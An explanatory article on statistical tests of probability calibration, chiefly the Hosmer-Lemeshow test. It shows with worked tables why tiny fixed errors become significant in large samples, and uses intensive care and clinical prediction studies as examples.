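# Calibration tests on large samples: why tiny errors become significant, and how to test whether miscalibration is large enough to matter

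## Calibration and the usual way to test it

Predicted probabilities are calibrated if events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other predicted value. Weather services, hospitals, lenders and developers of machine-learning classifiers all act on predicted probabilities, so they have reason to check calibration. The usual statistical tests check for exact calibration, which hardly any real model achieves. With a few hundred cases, these tests seldom detect small errors, but with a few hundred thousand, they can reject a model whose errors are too small to matter.

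### Forecasts, outcomes and the calibration curve

Suppose a forecaster states a chance of rain on each of 400 days and only ever uses four values. The counts here are invented.

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The last column estimates the calibration curve, which is the true event frequency as a function of the predicted probability. On a graph, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve is the diagonal. Miscalibration is any gap between the curve and the diagonal. This forecaster's predictions seem calibrated at 10% and 30%, too low at 60% and too high at 90%.

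A model is calibrated if E(Y | P) = P, where P is the prediction and Y is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call this "moderate" calibration. They call calibration "strong" if the predicted risk is correct for every combination of patient characteristics, which they regard as a utopian goal. A moderately calibrated model may predict 10% for patients with quite different risks, as long as their average risk is 10%.

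A calibrated model can still have no practical use. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every day. The forecaster is calibrated but lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens, and so can't tell a wet day from a dry one. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters with perfect calibration scores but different Brier scores. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better.) One scores 0 by correctly forecasting 0% or 100% every time, and the other scores 1/4 by forecasting 50% every day in a place where it rains half the time.

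Poor calibration does harm in medicine even when a model discriminates well. Van Calster and colleagues describe a validation of two cardiovascular risk models on 2 million British patients. The models discriminated about equally well, with an area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011.

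### P-values, false alarms and power

On the fifty days with a 90% forecast, it rained forty times, while the forecast implied forty-five. The difference could be due to a flaw in the forecasts or to bad luck. Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, a claim they assume is true for the test. Here, the claim is that the chance of rain on those days was 90%. They then calculate how often chance alone would produce a result at least this far from what the claim implies. Ten or more dry days out of fifty would occur about 2.5% of the time. This figure is a one-sided p-value, which here counts only shortfalls of rain. By convention, analysts reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

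Two kinds of mistake are possible under this convention. A type I error, or false alarm, is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and the 0.05 threshold holds its rate to about 5%. The opposite mistake is to miss a real flaw. Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis, so a test with 80% power misses the flaw one time in five.

Large samples do not raise the false-alarm rate. In *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, Henzi, Puke and Dimitriadis (2023) simulated exactly calibrated predictions and applied the most popular calibration test to them 1,000 times at each of four sample sizes. The test rejected 6.2% of the samples with 1,024 cases and 4.5% of those with 8,192. Power, however, increases with sample size. In a master's thesis comparing about 30 tests of fit for logistic regression, Ebrahim (2026) simulated data with a curved effect and fitted a model that left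 it out. The same test reached 80% power at about 150 cases and came close to 100% in the larger samples, which went up to 500.

### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow published that test in 1980 for logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Its usual form has five steps.

1. Sort the cases by predicted probability.
2. Cut the sorted list into ten groups of equal size.
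3. In each group, add up the predictions to get the expected number of events, E, and count the events that happened, O.
4. Divide (O − E)² by np(1 − p), where n is the number of cases in the group and p is their average prediction.
5. Add up the ten results and compare the total with a chi-square distribution.

$$\hat{C} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{(O_k - E_k)^2}{n_k\, p_k (1 - p_k)}$$

The divisor is the variance of the number of events in a group of n cases that each have probability p. Each term therefore compares the squared gap with the variation expected by chance, and for a calibrated model it averages about 1. Henzi and colleagues write the statistic with separate fractions for events and non-events, but the two versions are equal because a group with five more events than predicted has five fewer non-events. The chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom is the distribution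 of the sum of ten squared, independent, standard normal variables. Its average is 10, and it exceeds 18.3 5% of the time.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, spread evenly from 0 to 0.99, and the true probability is always 0.01 higher than the prediction. For example, a case with a prediction of 0.40 has a true probability of 0.41. The observed counts below are an invented but plausible sample from this model, with 100 cases in each group.

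| Group | Average prediction | Expected events | Observed events | Gap | np(1 − p) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0495 | 4.95 | 7 | 2.05 | 4.70 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.1485 | 14.85 | 13 | −1.85 | 12.64 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.2475 | 24.75 | 30 | 5.25 | 18.62 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 0.3465 | 34.65 | 33 | −1.65 | 22.64 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.4455 | 44.55 | 49 | 4.45 | 24.70 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.5445 | 54.45 | 58 | 3.55 | 24.80 | 0.51 |
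| 7 | 0.6435 | 64.35 | 61 | −3.35 | 22.94 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7425 | 74.25 | 79 | 4.75 | 19.12 | 1.18 |
| 9 | 0.8415 | 84.15 | 84 | −0.15 | 13.34 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.9405 | 94.05 | 96 | 1.95 | 5.60 | 0.68 |
| All | | 495 | 510 | 15 | | 6.42 |

For example, the gap in group 3 is 5.25, and its square, 27.56, divided by 18.62 gives 1.48. The total of 6.42 is far below the critical value of 18.3 and has a p-value of 0.78, so the test does not reject the model even though it is wrong at every value. The counts are invented, but most samples of 1,000 cases would give the same result. At that size the test has only about 7% power against this flaw, barely more than the 5% rate at which it rejects a perfect model.

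The test has ten degrees of freedom on new data, but eight on the data used to fit the model. Fitting a logistic regression makes the predictions add up to the observed number of events, and makes the gaps between predictions and outcomes cancel when each case is weighted by the model's score. These two constraints make the statistic smaller than it would be on new data. Subtracting two degrees of freedom is an approximation, which Hosmer and Lemeshow supported with simulations. It lowers the 5% threshold from 18.3 to 15.5.

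Software can use the wrong number of degrees of freedom. In Missing Data Solutions' *Prediction model* (2021), the R function for the test gives a statistic of 23.991 on 8 degrees of freedom for an external data set, with p = 0.0023. With the correct 10 degrees of freedom, p = 0.0076. Both results are significant at the 0.05 level, but a statistic of 17 would be significant with 8 degrees of freedom and not with 10.

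The formula squares the gaps so that predictions that are too low for some risk groups cannot cancel predictions that are too high for others. Finazzi, Poole and colleagues (2011), in *Calibration Belt for Quality-of-Care Assessment Based on Dichotomous Outcomes*, applied a mortality model to 194 patients of one Italian intensive care unit. Overall the model looked excellent, since 32% of patients died and it had predicted 33%. But the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic was high, at 32.4 on 10 degrees of freedom, because the model predicted too few deaths in some risk groups and too many in others.

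The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic is a single total, so it also doesn't show which risk groups have the largest gaps between predicted and observed outcomes. In *Partition for the Hosmer and Lemeshow test*, a published table of about 4,300 patients, the eighth group had 174 deaths, while the model predicted 149. That group contributes about 6.3 of a total of roughly 9.3. The model passes the test with either number of degrees of freedom, even though this group had 17% more deaths than predicted.

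The result also depends on how the analyst forms the groups. Henzi and colleagues took recalibrated predictions of credit card default for 6,000 people in Taiwan and ran the test with 5 to 20 groups and five reasonable ways of drawing the boundaries. The 80 p-values ranged from 0.00 to 0.91, and 24 of the tests rejected calibration. Part of that spread comes from ties, because recalibration had given many people identical predictions and some methods split tied cases according to their outcomes. But with twelve groups, just assigning boundary cases to the right-hand group instead of the left moved the p-value from 0.15 to 0.91.

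In *A Study on Reproducibility and the Reliability of the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, Yang and Yang (2025) applied the test to nine published models, using 5 to 16 groups. For many of them the p-value changed by as much as 0.6, but none crossed 0.05. The choice of groups matters most when the p-value is near 0.05 or when an analyst chooses them to get a preferred result.

### Intercept, slope and Spiegelhalter's z

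Two other common tests need no groups. The statistician David Cox proposed one in 1958. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fits a straight line

$$\text{logit(true probability)} = a + b \cdot \text{logit(predicted probability)}$$

to the outcomes. Perfect calibration requires an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1, and the test takes that pair of values as its null hypothesis. In practice analysts often estimate the intercept separately, with the slope fixed at 1, to see whether predictions are too high or too low in general. A positive intercept means they are too low. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk ones.

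The calibration intercept and slope show the direction and size of miscalibration, which a chi-square total does not. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival* tested a cardiac arrest score in Taiwan and found an intercept of +0.71, so the odds of regaining a pulse were about twice the predicted odds. The slope of 0.90 was compatible with 1. In 38,642 heart attack patients, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) reports predictions that were about right on average (intercept 0.019) but had a slope of 0.72.

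Cox's approach fits a straight line, so it can miss miscalibration that follows a curve. Van Calster and colleagues warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a calibration curve close to the diagonal. For the 194 intensive care patients, where the errors changed direction several times, Cox's approach gave a p-value of 0.048, while the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003.

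Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, started from the Brier score. If a prediction c is exactly right, the squared error (y − c)² has an expected value of c(1 − c). Subtracting the one from the other leaves (y − c)(1 − 2c), which should average out to zero over many cases. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation gives the formula in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025):

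$$z = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - c_i)(1 - 2c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1 - 2c_i)^2\, c_i (1 - c_i)}}$$

Under perfect calibration, z is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant. The subtraction is needed because the Brier score on its own reflects discrimination as well as calibration. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) warns against equating the Brier score with calibration.

The factor (1 − 2c) is positive for predictions below one half and negative above, so if a model predicts too low everywhere, its errors offset each other and the z test can miss them. The model in the worked table is almost the worst case, with an expected z of about 0.02 at 1,000 cases. The intercept is better at detecting this flaw, but 1,000 cases are still too few, since the table's 510 events exceed the 495 expected by only 1.15 standard deviations.

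### Exact calibration as the null hypothesis

All of these tests take exact calibration, or something it implies, as the null hypothesis. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data are compatible with that hypothesis. The data may be equally compatible with predictions that are off by several percentage points, especially if there are few cases. Many authors still treat a high p-value as proof of good calibration. *The role of systemic immune-inflammation Index*, a clinical study of severe pneumonia in children, cites Hosmer-Lemeshow p-values of 0.19 and 0.16 as evidence of "good calibration".

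To check how much a passing result shows, Yang and Yang took four published papers that had relied on the test and built a significantly better model from the same data for each. They take this as proof that the test misses inadequate models. Their results don't prove this, because adding a useful predictor improves discrimination even when the smaller model was already calibrated, and in one of the four cases the test did reject the original model when they re-ran it.

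The stronger objection to the Hosmer-Lemeshow test is about its power. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using it to "assess or prove calibration", partly because it often has too little power. Henzi and colleagues cite critics who call it "too powerful" because on very large data sets it rejects practically every model, including acceptable ones. Both complaints are fair because the null hypothesis allows no error, so the p-value depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the error. A model that is one point off will pass at 1,000 cases and fail once the sample is large enough.

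## Why a small fixed error becomes significant as the sample grows

The model in the worked table passed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test at 1,000 cases. With 100,000 cases from the same model, the test rejects it almost every time. The model is equally miscalibrated at both sample sizes, but the chance variation that the test compares its error against is ten times smaller at 100,000 cases.

### The fixed part and the random part

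Take the fifth group of that table, where the average prediction is 0.4455. The gap between the observed event rate and the average prediction has two parts. One is the model's error of 0.01, which stays the same however many cases come in. The other is chance, and with m cases in the group its standard deviation is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With 100 cases in the group, the standard error of the observed rate is 0.050, five times the calibration error of 0.01. With 10,000 cases it is 0.005, half the calibration error. Having 100 times as many cases cuts the standard error by a factor of ten, which makes the calibration error easier to distinguish from noise.

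The test measures each gap in units of this standard deviation. Write e for the true error in group k and Z for the chance part in those units, which is roughly a standard normal variable. The group's contribution to the statistic is then

$$\frac{(O_k - E_k)^2}{n_k\, p_k(1-p_k)} \approx \left( Z_k + e_k \sqrt{\frac{n_k}{p_k(1-p_k)}} \right)^2$$

This is an approximation because the outcomes vary according to the true probabilities, but the formula uses the predicted ones. For small errors the difference hardly matters.

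Multiplying out the square leaves three terms. The first, Z², averages 1, as it does for a calibrated model. The cross term averages 0 because Z is as likely to be negative as positive. The last term is not random at all. Adding it up over the groups gives the noncentrality parameter, the amount by which the miscalibration raises the expected statistic:

$$\lambda = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k\, e_k^2}{p_k(1-p_k)} = n \times \text{average of } \frac{e_k^2}{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

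The second form holds for groups of equal size. With ten groups, the statistic follows a noncentral chi-square distribution with mean 10 + λ. Ebrahim also describes the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic as noncentral chi-square when the model does not fit. When λ is 0, the distribution is the ordinary chi-square.

λ is proportional to the sample size and to the square of the error, so doubling the error has the same effect on λ as quadrupling the number of cases. A large λ can therefore come from a badly calibrated model or from a large sample.

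### The running example

The running example is the model from the worked table, where e is 0.01 in every group. The factor 1/(p(1 − p)) ranges from about 4.0 in the middle groups to 21.3 in the lowest, and it averages 8.2 over the ten groups. Multiplying this average by 0.01² and n gives λ = 0.00082n.

The test's power is then the probability that a noncentral chi-square variable with 10 degrees of freedom and this λ exceeds the 5% critical value of 18.3. In R, `pchisq(18.307, 10, ncp = 8.2, lower.tail = FALSE)` calculates the power for 10,000 cases.

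| Cases | True error | λ | Expected statistic | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 point | 0.82 | 10.8 | 7.6% |
| 5,000 | 1 point | 4.1 | 14.1 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 8.2 | 18.2 | 45% |
| 20,000 | 1 point | 16.4 | 26.4 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 1 point | 82 | 92 | over 99.99% |

With 1,000 cases, the error adds less than 1 to a statistic that averages 10 and often varies by four or five in either direction, so the test can hardly detect it. With 10,000, the expected statistic is almost equal to the critical value, so the model has a roughly even chance of passing. Two research groups could each validate the same model on 10,000 cases and report opposite results without either making a mistake.

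The same arithmetic gives a rule of thumb for predictions spread out like these. The test has slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a uniform error of about 1/√n, which is 3.2 percentage points at 1,000 cases, 1 point at 10,000, 0.3 points at 100,000, and 0.1 points at a million.

These figures are for new data. A logistic regression cannot have a uniform shortfall on the data used to fit it, but it can have other errors there, which also become significant as the sample grows. In *The Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness of Fit Test*, Rivera, Williams and colleagues simulated data with a curved effect that the fitted model left out. The test rejected the model in 62% of samples with 100 cases and in all samples with 800.

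### The intercept and the likelihood-ratio test

Tests that do not group cases have the same property. In the running example, the calibration intercept with the slope fixed at 1 is about 0.059, so the true odds are 6% higher overall than the predicted odds. The intercept does not change with the number of cases, n, but its standard error shrinks as about 2.44/√n, so z, the intercept divided by its standard error, grows with √n.

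The likelihood-ratio test checks the intercept and slope together. The likelihood is the probability that the predictions assign to the observed outcomes. The test statistic is twice the increase in log-likelihood from adjusting the predictions with the best-fitting intercept and slope. For calibrated predictions, it follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom and exceeds 5.99 5% of the time. In the running example, its noncentrality is about 0.0006n.

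| Cases | Standard error of intercept | Expected z | Power, intercept | Expected likelihood-ratio statistic | Power, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.77 | 12% | 2.6 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 2.4 | 68% | 8.0 | 58% |
| 20,000 | 0.017 | 3.4 | 93% | 13.9 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 0.0077 | 7.7 | over 99.99% | 61.6 | over 99.99% |

Both tests detect this error more readily than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test does. The error has the same sign everywhere, so the gaps reinforce one another when the intercept test adds them up before squaring. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test squares each group's gap separately, so its statistic includes separate noise from each of the ten groups. If the error changed sign from group to group, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test could detect it more readily than the other two.

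The sample size needed for rejection therefore depends on how sensitive the test is to the type of error. The expected value of Spiegelhalter's z also grows with √n, but because the test is barely sensitive to the error in the running example, that value does not reach 1.96 until about 13 million cases.

### Errors near 0 and 1 count most

The divisor p(1 − p) is largest at a prediction of one half and shrinks towards 0 and 1. Outcomes are less noisy at these extremes, so a given gap is easier to detect there. In the running example, the lowest and highest groups together contain a fifth of the cases but supply 48% of λ, while the two middle groups, with as many cases, supply 10%. A one-point error in the lowest group raises the statistic as much as a 2.3-point error in the fifth group.

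The contrast is sharper for single predictions. A case predicted at 1% adds 25 times as much to λ as a case predicted at 50% if both predictions are one percentage point too low.

Some users would want this weighting, because a prediction of 1% when the truth is 2% misses half the risk, whereas the difference between 50% and 51% rarely changes a decision. But the weights come from the variance of yes-or-no outcomes and are unrelated to the consequences of a decision. A clinic that treats patients above a 20% risk cares most about errors near 20%, where a one-point error gets only about a sixteenth of the weight it would get at 1%. So λ, even after dividing by n, measures how detectable the miscalibration is, and ranking two models by it can give a different order than ranking them by the harm they do.

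### Whether over-sensitivity is a defect

The statistician Joseph Berkson raised the problem in a 1938 article on the chi-square test, which the online anthology *Everything Is Correlated* quotes at length. He predicted that when a normal curve is fitted to some 200,000 real measurements of any kind, "the chi-square P will be small beyond any usual limit of significance". No real data follow a normal curve exactly, and a large enough sample exposes any departure, however slight. Berkson argued that a procedure whose result is known beforehand "is no test at all". Statisticians agree that a large sample is better than a small one, so if they already know what the test will find in a large sample, there seems to be no use in running it on a small one.

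A calibration test compares the calibration curve with the diagonal, much as a normality test compares data with the normal curve. A fitted model's coefficients are estimated from a finite sample, so they differ at least slightly from the best ones. The true relationship between the predictors and the outcome is unlikely to have exactly the form the modeller chose, and the people the model is later used on differ from those it was built on. The calibration curve would lie exactly on the diagonal only if all these errors cancelled at every predicted value.

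Others have made the same point about null hypotheses in general. I. J. Good remarked in 1950 that nobody needs data to know that a die is not perfectly symmetrical. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, in a 1990 passage reproduced in *On Hypothesis Testing III* (2024), held that the null hypothesis taken literally is always false, and asked why rejecting it was a big deal. Nester (1996), in *An Applied Statistician's Creed*, imagined an honest researcher saying, "I reject the null hypothesis because I collected enough samples."

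A simulation can produce exactly calibrated predictions. A test at the 5% level rejects these only about 5% of the time, however large the sample. So when the test rejects real models on large samples, it does so because they are miscalibrated.

A test is consistent if its power against any fixed error approaches 100% as the sample grows. Statisticians value this property because a test without it could keep missing a serious flaw however large the sample. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test is consistent against every error that doesn't cancel out when averaged within its groups. If predictions are too high in one half of a group and too low by the same amount in the other, the test can't detect the error at any sample size. Any consistent test of exact calibration will reject the running example once the sample is large enough. Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit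 of logistic regression models in large samples*, describe this behaviour as a problem, because practically irrelevant discrepancies become more and more likely to cause rejection. The test's defenders and critics agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether exact calibration is worth testing.

The reply to Berkson is that testing an exact hypothesis can be useful even if more data will almost surely overturn it. The encyclopedia article *Goodness of Fit* credits this defence to William Cochran in 1952 and to Chapman in 1958, and compares such hypotheses to scientific theories, which new data also tend to overturn. Part of Cochran's article, *The χ² Test of Goodness of Fit*, covers the differing opinions at the time on how useful the test is to scientists.

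The defence has some force for calibration. If a model underpredicts risk by one percentage point across 100,000 patients, 1,000 more events occur than it predicted, which would matter to an insurer or a hospital planning its beds. In the lowest risk group of the running example, the model predicts a rate of 4.95% when the true rate is 5.95%, so it misses about one event in six. The error is also easy to fix, because adding 0.01 to each prediction removes it. A modeller looking for things to fix therefore has good reason to want a sensitive test.

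Berkson's last step also goes too far. Even when we know the hypothesis is false, a small sample gives some information about how far off it is. If a model with predictions like these fails the test at 1,000 cases, its error is probably well above one point, unless the rejection is a false alarm. We can't infer this from a rejection at a million cases.

The defence is much weaker when someone must decide whether to use the model. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance?*, separates two complaints that are often confused: a rejected null hypothesis may still be true, and even when it is false, the effect may not be important. In large samples, the first becomes less of a concern and the second becomes the main one. Nester points out that replacing the zero in a null hypothesis with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁰ gives practically the same test result. A model that passes a test of zero error would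 also pass a test of an error of 10⁻¹⁰, so passing does not show that the error is exactly zero.

In 1954 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann wrote that statisticians usually do not want to reject a hypothesis unless it is false "to an extent sufficient to matter", and proposed testing for that instead. Their example was the hypothesis that the sex ratio is the same in two populations, which nobody believes to be exactly true. Their approach requires someone to decide how much error matters, which no formula can determine.

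Reporting the size of the error with a confidence interval helps. Sterne (2003), in *Null points*, reworked an example from a later paper by Berkson about a physician who judges the sex of a fetus. In one set of judgments the odds of success were 1.5, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 5.32. In the other they were 1.02, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.15. Neither result is significant, but the second nearly rules out any useful skill, while the first rules out very little.

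In the running example, suppose the estimated intercept equals its true value of 0.059. At 1,000 cases, the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.21, so the true odds could be anywhere from 9% lower than predicted to 23% higher. At 100,000 cases, the interval runs from 0.044 to 0.075, which puts the odds between 4% and 8% higher than predicted. The larger sample gives a highly significant result, but also much better evidence that the error is small. A reader who sees only the p-values will think the larger study shows a worse model.

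### A stricter significance level

Requiring a smaller p-value delays rejection of the running example only until the sample grows somewhat larger. The table shows the critical value of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test at four significance levels and the number of cases at which the expected statistic reaches it.

| Significance level | Critical value | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.3 | 10,100 |
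| 0.01 | 23.2 | 16,100 |
| 0.001 | 29.6 | 23,900 |
| 0.000001 | 46.9 | 45,000 |

Making the significance level 50,000 times stricter allows a sample only about 4.4 times larger at the same rejection rate. The upper tail of the chi-square distribution falls off roughly exponentially, so the critical value grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/level, while λ grows in direct proportion to n. To keep the rejection rate for this model at about one half with 100,000 cases, the level would have to be around 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and smaller still with 200,000.

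A very strict significance level also makes the test miss more real errors in smaller samples. Suppose predictions run from 0 to 0.95 and are all five percentage points too low. With 1,000 cases, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test detects this error nearly nine times in ten at the 0.05 level, but less than half the time at 0.001.

Some methods automatically tighten the significance threshold as the sample grows. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, compute the probability that a set of forecasts is calibrated by comparing two models of the outcomes. The calibrated model uses the predictions as they are, and the other adjusts them with a fitted intercept and slope. The comparison uses the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty of log n for each of the second model's two extra parameters. If the two models start out equally probable, as in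 the paper's illustrations, the calibrated model remains more probable until the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 2 log n. With 2 degrees of freedom, this is equivalent to testing at a significance level of 1/n.

In the running example, the expected likelihood-ratio statistic at 10,000 cases is 8.0, and the threshold is 18.4. Given a sample with that statistic, the model would have a 99.5% probability of being calibrated, although it is wrong at every value. The expected statistic exceeds the threshold from about 31,000 cases. At 100,000 cases it is 61.6 against a threshold of 23.0, and the probability of calibration is below one in a hundred million, although the error is still one percentage point.

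## What large samples did in intensive care and in forecasting

Intensive care researchers ran into this problem in the 2000s, as their databases grew from a few thousand patients to tens of thousands. Intensive care units use mortality models as benchmarks. A model predicts how many of a unit's patients will die, given how ill they were on arrival, and the unit compares that number with its actual deaths. A poorly calibrated model makes units look better or worse than they are, so researchers checked calibration, usually with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test.

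### Simulated patients

Kramer and Zimmerman (2007), in *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care*, used simulation to measure the effect of sample size. They generated 1,000 data sets at each of three sizes: 5,000 and 10,000 patients, roughly as many as earlier mortality models used, and 50,000, roughly as many as newer models used. Each patient's risk of death depended on 23 variables. When the predictions were exactly right, the number of patients did not affect the test. They then repeated the simulation with an observed mortality that differed from the prediction by 0.4 percentage points, or four deaths per 1,000 patients.

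| Patients | Share of data sets in which the test rejected the model |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 34% |
| 50,000 | 100% |

The paper gives the error as "0.4%", which must mean percentage points, because a relative error of 0.4% would barely raise the rejection rate above 5%, even with 50,000 patients. The rejection rates follow the pattern the noncentrality formula predicts but climb a little faster with sample size. Given 34% at 10,000 patients, the formula implies about 17% at 5,000.

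A model with this error would usually pass the test on 5,000 patients and always fail it on 50,000. Kramer and Zimmerman concluded that a significant result does not necessarily mean a model is useless or suspect. They advised still using the test, but interpreting it alongside the number of patients, the observed and predicted deaths in each tenth of risk, and other measures of calibration.

*External validation of prognostic models for critically ill patients* (2007) applied four mortality models to 41,239 admissions in a Dutch national registry, and then to smaller random subsamples. The calibration tests were "extremely sensitive to sample size", and the study advised against using them in this setting. It recommended adjusting a poorly fitting model to the local data instead. Testing on a small subsample doesn't solve the problem, because the measures of discrimination and accuracy varied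 widely in small samples.

### One model, three years

Harrison, Lone and colleagues (2014), in *External validation of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)*, tested the ICNARC model, which predicts whether intensive care patients will die in hospital, on 23,269 admissions to 24 Scottish units from 2007 to 2009. Its developers had built it on data from the rest of the UK. Harrison and colleagues ran the Hosmer-Lemeshow test on each year and on all three years together.

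| Year | Admissions | Predicted mortality | Observed mortality | Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic | p-value | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7,396 | 31.2% | 31.0% | 3.5 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 2008 | 7,994 | 29.7% | 29.3% | 12.7 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| 2009 | 7,879 | 29.6% | 28.8% | 10.8 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| All | 23,269 | 30.1% | 29.7% | 18.8 | 0.043 | 1.02 |

The model passes in each of the three years but fails on the pooled data, even though the overall gap was larger in 2009 (0.8 points) than in the pooled data (0.4 points).

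Pooling the three years reduced the noise without changing the predictions or outcomes. In a group made up of a tenth of the patients, with a risk of about 30%, the standard error of the observed death rate falls from about 1.7 points in one year to 0.95 points in all three. The pooled statistic exceeds its expected value of 10 by 8.8. If that excess reflects a real error, the excess in each year would be about a third as large, and the test would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the error in any one year. The model would pass in all three years nearly 60% of the time, so the yearly and pooled results do not contradict each other.

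The error is small and may also be due to chance, since a perfectly calibrated model gets a p-value of 0.043 or lower about once in 23 samples. The joint test of intercept and slope did not reject the model on the pooled data (p = 0.07), and the 95% interval for observed mortality, 29.1% to 30.3%, includes the predicted 30.1%.

The older APACHE II model, which the Scottish units were using at the time, had a larger error. It predicted an average mortality of 33.0%, and its Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic was 214 on nearly the same patients. The test also rejected it in every year, with statistics of 45, 85 and 120.

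Because the test is sensitive to sample size, Harrison and colleagues also reported the intercept and slope, and they concluded that the ICNARC model performed well. They had good reason to discount the significant p-value, since the sample was large and the measured error was small.

### Small studies that pass poor models

Most clinical validations use far smaller samples, and the test then tends to miss errors large enough to matter. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10% for 200 patients whose true average risk is 15%. With ten groups, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test would miss this error about half the time.

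*Development and validation of a predictive model for chronic pain*, a study of patients after lung surgery, reports a p-value of 0.765 in its validation group and describes the calibration as excellent. But the calibration slope in that group was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 1.02. At the lower end of that interval, and with an intercept of zero, a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to a true risk of about 25%. The data are therefore compatible with both good and very poor calibration. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and bleeding, makes the same mistake in its methods section, which states that a p-value above 0.05 "indicates acceptance of the null hypothesis" that calibration is good.

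A poorly calibrated model can pass the Hosmer-Lemeshow test even on a large sample. In *A Cross‐Nationally Validated Nomogram for Cardiometabolic Multimorbidity in Overweight/Obese Older Adults*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) built a model on Chinese survey data to estimate who has at least two of diabetes, heart disease and stroke, then applied it to 8,180 Americans. The test gave p = 0.577, although 1.51 times as many people had the condition as the model predicted. They attribute this to the test's limited power to detect a systematic shift.

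With 8,180 people, that can't be the reason. The predictive values in the study imply that at least 6.4% of the participants, more than 520 people, had the condition, and the ratio of 1.51 then implies at least 345 predicted cases. The statistic must be at least the square of the total gap between observed and predicted cases divided by the total variance, which is about 90 here, but the reported statistic is 6.6. The p-value therefore cannot come from testing the original predictions on these people. The software may have run the test on predictions already refitted to the American data. Wei and colleagues also reported the ratio, the intercept and the slope, and recommended recalibrating the model before using it outside China.

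### Sample size as an excuse

The warning about large samples is now familiar enough that researchers also apply it to small ones. In *A parsimonious nomogram for individualized prediction of 1-year functional outcome after STN-DBS*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 184 patients with Parkinson's disease would function poorly a year after brain-stimulation surgery. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic was 16.9 on 8 degrees of freedom (p = 0.031). Citing the test's known sensitivity to sample size and grouping, they relied mainly on the calibration curve and judged calibration generally acceptable.

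Sample size cannot explain this rejection. With 184 patients and predictions spread like those in the running example, predicting one percentage point too low for every patient would raise the expected statistic by only about 0.15, so the test would reject that model barely more often than a perfectly calibrated one. The observed statistic is 8.9 above its expected value for a perfectly calibrated model. A uniform error of nearly eight points would produce that increase on average.

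The study's own figures are in the same range. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 6.2 points on the smoothed curve and 9.6 points across tenths of predicted risk. The 9.6 is partly noise, since groups of about 18 patients would show an average gap of around 7 points even if the model were perfect. Zhang and colleagues make a stronger argument about grouping, because the choice of groups can change a p-value a lot. A perfect model would also get a p-value this low in about one of 32 samples. Both points are reasons to be unsure about the model, but neither is evidence that its calibration is acceptable.

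Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification*, predicted kidney injury in patients with sepsis. Their model passed the calibration test on the 1,102 patients used to build it (p = 0.106) but failed on the 471 held back for validation (p = 0.0024). They wrote that the significant result "likely reflects the known sensitivity of this test to sample size". If sample size were the cause, the model should have failed on the larger group instead. A more likely explanation is that the model fits the patients it was built on better than new ones.

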